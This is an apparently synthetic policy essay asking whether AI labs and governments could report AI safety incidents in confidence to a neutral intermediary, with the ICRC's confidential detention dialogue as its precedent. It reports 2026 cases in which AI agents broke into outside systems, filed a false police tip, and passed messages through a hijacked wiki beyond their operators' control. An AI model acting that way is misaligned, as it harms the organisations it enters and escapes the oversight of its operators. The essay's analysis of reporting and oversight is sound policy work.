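# Could a confidential neutral intermediary receive AI safety incident reports from states and labs?

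## The question, and the AI incidents that raise it

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of failures and near misses so that others who run similar equipment can avoid them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have well-established systems for this, but those for AI are new and patchy. Labs, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, increasingly run those models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by browsing websites, writing code and using other software. During 2026, agents from several labs entered other organisations' computer systems, and some of the owners learned of it only months later.

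One proposal is to let labs and governments report such events in confidence to a neutral intermediary, a body that receives information from parties who distrust one another or their regulator, takes no side and cannot punish. A lab would report what its own models had done. A government would report incidents involving the AI systems its agencies use, or what another party's agent had done on its networks. Each report would say what the system did, when someone noticed, which safeguard failed and what the operator changed afterwards. The intermediary would promise not to reveal who had reported, to use the material only for prevention, and to share the lessons without identifying anyone. The closest precedent is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which raises breaches of the laws of war in private with the party responsible.

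### What "in confidence" could mean

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies reporting systems by who can learn the reporter's identity, and it distinguishes "confidential" from "anonymous" reporting. Suppose a lab discovers that its agent has broken into a hospital's booking system. If the lab signs its report and the intermediary tells nobody who sent it, the report is confidential. An engineer at the lab could instead report anonymously by sending the same account from an untraceable address. The engineer would not have to trust the intermediary, but the intermediary could not contact the engineer to ask which safeguard failed.

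Evidentiary privilege would matter if the hospital sued and its lawyers asked a judge to order the intermediary to hand over the lab's report. The intermediary could refuse if it had a privilege, but might have to comply if it had only promised confidentiality.

Limited immunity, or safe harbour, protects whoever reports an incident from some penalties. A regulator might agree not to fine the lab for the break-in if the lab reported it within a few days, even though everyone knows which lab it was. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended piloting such protections in its September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* to encourage candid, early reports.

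A lab could have any one of these protections without the others. For example, immunity from a regulator's fine would not protect it from the hospital's lawsuit, and a privilege in court would not prevent press coverage. The intermediary can keep reports confidential and accept unsigned ones, but only a legislature or a court can create a privilege, and only the authority that would otherwise impose a penalty, or the law it acts under, can waive that penalty.

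### What would count as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Usage varies. Wei and Heim, for instance, treat near misses as one kind of incident and call the other kind "harm events".

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to a company statement that Gibson (2026) reproduces at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The material they downloaded appears to have been public already. OpenAI decided that the episode fell below its threshold for disclosure, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Labs have a great deal of discretion over whether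 to disclose near misses like this one, because there is often no injured party to complain.

The US government added a narrower term in October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while labs train and evaluate advanced agents. The term is "control incident", short for the administration's "super intelligence control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the guidance's central definition. A control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and thereby compromises the rules, controls or security measures that its operator meant to confine the task or keep people in charge of it.

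An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the lab felt its effects. It falls outside the definition if an outsider directed the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions in text that the agent would read. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, though one event can be both. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

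Hoefer's example of a control incident involves an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. Instead, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department site in May and August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked anything.

### Four cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise meant to involve only fictional ones. Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been instructed to invent and perform sample tasks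 on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.

OpenAI published its own chronology of the first case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The fullest record of the Medicare case is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order. Google has given few dates, and most of what is available comes from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Anthropic's date for the false tip appears in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and Hoefer gives the later steps.

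| Case | Event | Detection by the lab | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July (first alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July, though Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Prime Minister |
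| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July, when the outside evaluator told the labs | Google says it told them; no date published | 18 September, when Google confirmed a press report |
| Anthropic's model and Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October, by Anthropic and the police |

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July, a day before OpenAI's agents found the credentials they used there.

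Accounts of the Medicare delay differ in length, mainly because they start counting at different points. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts as 84 days. That figure seems to combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the notice. The parliamentary documents place the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, and OpenAI's email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, so 83 days passed on either country's calendar. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month, counting from the company's discovery of the breach, which its security team had logged by 12 August, 29 days before it wrote to Australia.

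The difference matters for the proposal, because a confidential channel could shorten only the time in which a lab knows and does not tell. It could do nothing about the time in which the lab has not noticed. In the Philadelphia case nearly all the delay was of the second sort. The police called a lag of two months "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, but Anthropic had spent most of that time unaware that the tip existed. (The tip went into spam and never reached investigators.)

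OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack the platform had just announced affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in an internal investigation. It realised that its agents were the attackers only when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. An intermediary with both companies' reports might have made the connection a day sooner, but not much earlier than that.

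A better opportunity to report came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. A near-miss report in early June could have warned other labs, and perhaps OpenAI's own management, but someone would have had to recognise the behaviour as a near miss.

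Silence mattered more in the Medicare and Gemini cases. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency checked once a day. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, so OpenAI was not the only slow party. Google heard about the Gemini break-ins in late July and said nothing in public for most of two months. It has not named the three companies, as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot check how promptly it told them.

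The public first heard of the four cases from a victim (Hugging Face), a head of government whose agency was the victim, a newspaper, and, in Philadelphia, the lab and the police on the same day. None of the cases first became public through an official reporting scheme. GovAI found the same pattern more widely, with people learning of recent incidents from independent researchers, labs, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. These incidents all became public, but a confidential channel would be most useful for those that never do, and nobody outside the labs can say how many there are.

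In the Gemini case, the exercise was run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several labs. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues were behind similar incidents with other labs' models, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Irregular therefore did part of an intermediary's job by finding a fault that affected competing labs and warning each of them. But it was hardly neutral, since the fault was partly its own, and it could see only the tests it ran.

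Whether the false tip counts as a reportable incident depends on the definition used. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. It is therefore unclear whether the model compromised any control, and a lab that reported only control incidents could plausibly leave the episode out, though the police would probably disagree with that choice.

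### Why a lab might keep quiet

OpenAI says it delayed in the Medicare case because it wanted to finish investigating and hand over a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company also promises to work with Australia on how labs and governments disclose such events.

There was some reason to wait for the full account. OpenAI's security team wrote in the first email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early findings are often wrong in this way, and a company that shares them must expect someone to compare them with the later version. A lawyer might start building a case from a discrepancy that an engineer at another lab would treat as a detail.

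Reporting an incident can bring regulatory scrutiny even if no one sues. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and according to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Governments also have reasons to be cautious about reporting. The documents released in Canberra show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready to. A state that reports a vulnerability in its own systems also has to consider who else will read the report.

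Silence also has drawbacks. Much of the anger in Australia and Philadelphia was about the delay, and a lab that expects an incident to become public anyway is better off disclosing it first. This incentive is weakest for near misses and incidents with no outside victim, which are the least likely to become public on their own.

Wei and Heim attribute the difficulty to the two purposes a reporting system can serve, which are learning from failures and holding someone responsible for them. They found few systems that achieve both, because the two tend to require opposite designs. A voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator will receive few of them if the reporters expect fines.

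According to Hoefer, a useful report sets out exactly what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Other labs need all of these details to prevent the same failure. But a plaintiff could also use them to prove negligence, a regulator could use them to justify a penalty, and a rival could use them to learn what the lab is building. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, disclosed that the company had an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing such details would make a report safer to file, but other labs would learn much less from it.

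## Where labs must or may report AI incidents today

The European Union and California already require labs to report some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Labs can also report voluntarily to US federal agencies, and six companies exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Under all four laws, the lab's report goes to an authority that can penalise the lab, or to one that may pass the report to such an authority. The laws' definitions are also so narrow that labs may not have had to report any of the four cases from 2026. The voluntary channels accept reports of more kinds of events but cannot protect a lab from a fine or a lawsuit.

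### The four laws

The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, originally SB 315. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a fine for failing to report.

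| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Receiver | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
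| Other possible readers | National authorities | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, including the Attorney General | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Maximum fine | 3% of annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the lab 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

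For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's would be $15 million. A large lab would probably worry more about the possible consequences of reporting to a US state than about the fine for not reporting.

### What counts as serious in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". They must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not set a deadline in days.

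An incident is serious if it leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably led to none of these. European Commission guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack, but Fischer and Presta conclude that it remains unclear whether it had to.

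According to act legal, the Commission has published a template for these reports and assures companies that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A lab's lawyers would welcome that assurance, but it falls well short of limited immunity, and the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

The EU AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a dialogue does not settle its concerns, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and require the company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company can be fined solely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a demand for documents, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. These powers took effect on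 2 August 2026, when the unit that uses them had 36 people, as The Next Web reported.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain, but a filing is still not confidential, since the public may learn who made it. In September, for example, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had reported a second incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes the incident, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. The site was a dormant wiki, which the agents used to pass messages to one another.

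Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the deadline. He said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. A lab that must describe its fixes precisely has a reason to finish investigating before it reports, which conflicts with the demand for speed. OpenAI gave that reason for its delay in the Medicare case.

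### What counts as critical in the American states

The three states use essentially the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a lab loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
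- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

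OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without meaningful oversight. But the states' definition also depends on the scale of the harm, and California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Deception of the developer is the only trigger that does not require actual harm. Even under that trigger, a lab could argue that its model had not deceived anyone, that the test was designed to elicit the behaviour, or that the episode did not reveal a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

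SB 53 is supposed to supply evidence about AI risks on which later policy can build, but if California hears only about deaths, enormous losses and proven deception, it will learn little from the failures that come before them. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the state's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they claim. They call on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

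Lower thresholds would not necessarily have helped the victims. OpenAI's security team had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the state laws had covered it, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's deadline on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to a state office in the US, and Services Australia might have heard nothing. The reporting sections of the three laws do not require a lab to notify the organisation that its agent entered, and California's list of bodies that may receive a forwarded report includes no foreign government.

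The laws also require little detail. A report must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states also provide for recording whether the incident involved the lab's internal use of a model. A lab could meet these requirements without identifying the safeguard that failed, which is what another lab would most want to know.

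All three states are more accommodating than the EU in letting a lab amend its report when it learns more. The lab can therefore file before finishing its investigation, but officials will then hold both versions.

### Who can read a report to a state

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

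The exemptions do much less to protect a lab from the government. In Illinois, the lab must send its report to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties. New York's new office must consider forwarding reports to the state's Attorney General. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward reports to state agencies after "strongly" considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

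The reporting sections contain no evidentiary privilege either. New York and Illinois do not let private parties sue over violations of their laws, but all three laws preserve existing rights and remedies. A company that suffered a break-in could therefore sue the lab on other grounds and ask the court for the lab's report to the state.

SB 53 forbids labs to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, and certain people inside the company. Illinois adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients. Neither state lists an independent intermediary, so an engineer who wrote to one could not count on these provisions. In the EU, the Commission has created confidential channels through which employees and users can report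 suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). These reports go to the regulator and concern a lab's wrongdoing, so they are more useful for enforcement than for sharing lessons.

The state laws leave one possible role for an intermediary. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. The federal document need not require any report to California. If the federal government named an intermediary as the receiver, a lab might in principle meet its California duty by reporting there. New York would still require a copy at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that included independent audits.

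All these duties fall on developers. None of the laws requires a government to report incidents involving the AI systems its own agencies use, and California and New York both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The proposed intermediary would cover governments as well as labs, but existing reporting laws offer almost nothing to build on for government reports.

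### Washington and Canberra

No US federal law clearly requires labs to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment. But in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how labs should alert federal officials. The task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), a much wider scope than that of the state laws.

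No statute backs the demand, so it relies on labs wanting to stay on good terms with the administration. That may be enough for a while. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. But a political demand has no fixed threshold, no deadline more exact than "immediately", and no rule about who may read a lab's report. A receiver in the Department of War would also deter most foreign governments and many foreign companies from reporting.

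Fischer and Presta add that labs bear little responsibility under current US law when an agent hacks someone on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and it is hard to identify a person who intended what an agent did. If they are right, a lab risks less by reporting such a break-in to federal officials, but it also has less reason to report in the hope of lenient treatment.

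Australia's plans are still proposals. Given what happened with Medicare, a duty to notify the victim directly, wherever it is, would fill a gap left by the American state laws.

### What the next lab might learn

A lab that studied the Hugging Face case could easily conclude that OpenAI made a mistake by reporting to the EU. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about an attack that it may have had no duty to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during testing, voluntarily gave the Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

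The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has so far "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies, so the inquiry that followed OpenAI's notice had not become a formal proceeding by 6 December.

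The notice did not necessarily prompt the inquiry. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both gone public about the attack in July, so the AI Office would have heard about it from the news. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so a lab that had reported nothing could have received one. According to Constantin, the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

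The case gives a lab little reason to keep quiet about an incident that will become public anyway. It does more to discourage labs from reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed. If a lab's agent explored another company's network during a test, took nothing and left no obvious trace, the lab's lawyers could argue that this was not a serious incident. They could add that the AI Act exempts research activities, which some lawyers think includes testing. Reporting the episode anyway would start an exchange in which the Commission could demand more documents and fine the lab for an incomplete answer, so many lawyers would advise against it.

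The dispute over the research exemption could change which incidents labs must report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. If the Commission establishes that reading, labs will find it harder to treat escapes during testing as outside the law. If it loses, labs will be free to choose whether to report many of the incidents that other labs most need to hear about, since the Hugging Face, Gemini and Philadelphia cases all arose from tests.

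### The voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum is the most established of the voluntary channels. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

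- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats to the models themselves, such as the methods of a group trying to steal one;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattack skills and the ability to act autonomously.

Forum members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations or incident response plans. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief does not describe any.

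A break-in by a lab's own agent fits only partly into these categories. The lab could share the weakness that the agent exploited, or warn the other labs that a model had shown a new capability, without disclosing that the agent had entered a hospital's network or how long the lab took to notice. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It hopes to admit other AI companies and is exploring how to share information with governments, but its only current members are six American companies.

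GovAI wants mandatory regimes to include near misses. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits most of them better, because broad mandatory rules would bury important reports under trivial ones and make companies more guarded. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding a wider duty, since they would have to comply with it, but their worry about volume is reasonable. In a large lab, agents may often try forbidden actions and fail. But a purely voluntary system can miss warnings like the late-May episode at OpenAI.

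The Forum also says that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts once a lab has learned facts that justify a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred. A detailed confidential report to an intermediary could later serve as evidence of when the lab knew those facts. The lab would therefore want its lawyers to read every report first, which would make the reports slower and vaguer.

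The broadest US channel for near misses is the one NIST, the NSA and CISA created in October with their voluntary guidance on control incidents. Labs can use it to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls on labs to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A report based on that work would be far more useful than the short statement the states require, but its detail would also make it more dangerous to the lab in court. American labs may be more willing to talk to these agencies because they are not AI regulators. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, and few governments that are not US allies would tell it about weaknesses in their own systems.

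FLARE-AI is a system for reporting flaws in AI, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard. People can report a flaw before it has led to any incident, so flaw reports are a good way to warn labs about a shared weakness, like the one behind the Gemini break-ins. They are a poor substitute for incident reports, which would also cover how an operator responded after something went wrong.

### The SAFE proposal

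So far, the closest thing to a confidential intermediary is a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published it on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so some of the companies with the most to report may have had no part in writing the plan.

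SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish guidance and reusable tests. It is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The contributors want it to be neutral, so that no company or part of the industry controls its findings, and to treat open and proprietary AI systems alike.

Unlike the three state laws, SAFE would provide for timely notice to affected organisations. This would have addressed much of the anger in Australia, but it makes it harder to promise confidentiality. A hospital that is told about a break-in will want to know whose agent was responsible, and may be able to work that out from its own records.

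The draft sets deadlines of four business days, 30 days and 90 days. Even the shortest is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, so a lab with a critical safety incident might have to report to a state first. Governments would take part in the exchange as "non-controlling observers". A lab would want to know whether an observer could read its report, because the observer might also be its regulator.

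SAFE offers no safe harbour. Its contributors say it would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations, and a private group could not waive a government's penalties anyway. A lab that reported to SAFE would still be exposed to fines and lawsuits, and its report would be another document a plaintiff could request. The plan is a request for comments and is still a draft.

### What is missing

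The recommendations in GovAI's September brief would mostly strengthen the official regimes. It proposes that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data labs must preserve;
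6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports;
7. make labs plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry hears the lessons.

The first two changes would make the law cover much of what happened in 2026. Better tracing would also give labs more reason to report, since a lab gains less by staying silent if the victim can identify its agent anyway. Only the proposal for safe harbours would make candour less risky for the lab, and that protection would bind only the authority that agreed to it. GovAI's seven points do not include a neutral receiver.

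No existing channel combines confidentiality, legal protection, independence from labs and regulators, and openness to rival states. A lab in California can keep its report from the public, but the state government still receives it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can report incidents without telling the government only if they share them with competitors. SAFE might eventually offer confidentiality and independence, but not legal protection. It would also let governments observe other parties' incidents, whereas the proposed intermediary depends on governments being willing to report their own.

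## How the Red Cross conducts confidential dialogue

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) persuades wartime enemies to discuss their own failures with it, which rival states have not done with a shared outsider through any of the AI channels. ICRC staff visit prisons run by governments and armed groups that are fighting each other, tell each side privately what is wrong, and normally keep the findings from the public.

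### The mandate, and why the ICRC stays quiet

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation founded in Geneva in 1863. Its mandate comes from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, four treaties that every state has ratified and that protect people in war who are not fighting or can no longer fight. States have also adopted the Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which task the ICRC with working for the "faithful application" of this law.

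In a war between states, the Geneva Conventions entitle the ICRC to visit prisoners of war and civilian internees. A state may prohibit visits to prisoners of war only as an exceptional and temporary measure for imperative military necessity, according to the summary of Article 126 in HaMoked's *Geneva Convention (III) relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*. In a civil war, or in unrest that falls short of war, the ICRC can only offer its services, and the authorities may refuse.

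Authorities usually accept the ICRC's offer to visit detainees. Aeschlimann (*Protection of detainees*, 2005) estimated that about 75% of the settings where the ICRC visited detainees were not armed conflicts, so the authorities there had no legal duty to let it in. Aeschlimann, who ran the ICRC division responsible for this work, attributed their consent to the organisation's experience, the practical value of the visits and the good publicity that often follows. In 2004 the ICRC visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places. This record is encouraging for a voluntary AI body, though the ICRC had been visiting prisoners since the First World War.

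Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to agree to prison visits. Officials would be less likely to let the ICRC in or talk frankly if they expected to read about their prisons in the press or hear an ICRC employee testify about them. The ICRC (2016) adds, in a memorandum on its legal position, that its staff move around war zones without armed protection and depend on the trust of every side for their safety.

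In its protection policy, the ICRC (2008) calls confidential dialogue "a strategic choice" and says that it is "not an end in itself". The ICRC therefore has a reason to break confidentiality if it no longer helps detainees. A post on the ICRC's legal blog describes the purpose of the dialogue as "rectification rather than retribution". ICRC staff want the authority to stop mistreating detainees now, and they leave punishment to others.

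### From the prison gate to the report

Before any visit, the authority must accept five conditions, which Aeschlimann sets out:

- ICRC delegates (its field staff) can meet every detainee in the category that the two sides have agreed on;
- they can see all the premises that detainees use, including the punishment cells;
- they can come back;
- they can talk to detainees of their choice without witnesses;
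- the authority gives them a list of detainees or lets them compile one.

Without these conditions, an authority could stage a visit. In June 1944 an ICRC representative went to Theresienstadt, a camp the Nazis had disguised as a model settlement for propaganda. SS officers escorted the representative throughout and allowed no private conversation with the Jewish internees, and the representative failed to recognise what the camp was. The treaty then in force provided for private interviews only as a general rule. According to Aeschlimann, this visit was a particular reason the 1949 Conventions set a procedure that allows no exceptions.

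The delegates first meet the prison's managers, then tour the buildings with the staff. They spend most of the visit interviewing detainees in private, in a place the delegates choose, such as a cell, the library or the exercise yard. They ask for a detainee's consent before repeating anything that person has told them. They then meet the managers again to compare their account with what the detainees said, and to make recommendations.

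The ICRC may then send a written report to the prison or to a higher level of government. Delegates also return to check that nobody has punished the detainees for talking, and they keep track of registered detainees who are moved between prisons. If the authorities are willing to improve conditions but lack the means, the ICRC may train the guards, repair the latrines or bring in a specialist.

The government must also keep the report confidential. It can share the report within the ministry concerned and with other parts of the executive that have to act on it, but not with parliament or the courts. The ICRC applies this restriction to the report's content as well as the document, so it covers an official's email that repeats what the report says. If a body with these rules had been involved in the Medicare case, the Australian minister who released the messages about it would have had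 to withhold any passage that repeated the body's communications.

The ICRC treats what it reports as allegations and expects the authority to investigate them itself. It also warns against taking a mild report as proof that there are no problems, because delegates may not have seen every cell, or a detainee may have refused to let them pass on a complaint. If a government publishes only the flattering parts of a report, the ICRC reserves the right to publish everything it has.

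### What happens when private talks fail

The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) sets out guidelines with four steps for responding to violations, such as when delegates learn that guards at a military prison are beating detainees.

The ICRC always starts with bilateral dialogue. It might speak to the prison's commander, and then to the defence ministry if the beatings continue.

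If that fails, it may discreetly approach a third party that has influence over the government, such as an ally that supplies its weapons. The guidelines call this "humanitarian mobilization". All states have undertaken to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, so the ally has some obligation to help. The ICRC approaches only third parties that it has every reason to believe will keep the matter confidential, and tells them only what is strictly necessary. Other governments may therefore still learn about a problem that a government discusses with the ICRC in confidence.

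The next option is a public statement about the quality of the dialogue. The ICRC might announce that it is concerned about the government's response to its recommendations on the treatment of detainees. It would not describe the beatings, say which law they broke or reveal what it had recommended. The statement puts pressure on the government and prevents people from mistaking the ICRC's silence for approval.

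The last resort is public condemnation, in which the ICRC states that acts attributable to a particular party broke the law. It must satisfy four conditions first:

1. The violations are serious, and the party has repeated them or is likely to.
2. Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they happened and how extensive they were.
3. Private talks have failed to stop them, and so has any approach to third parties.
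4. Publicity would be in the interest of the people who are suffering or at risk.

For the fourth condition, the ICRC considers those people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones. It also accepts a greater responsibility when it witnesses especially serious events that the public doesn't know about. According to Aeschlimann, detainees generally fear being abandoned by the ICRC more than they want publicity.

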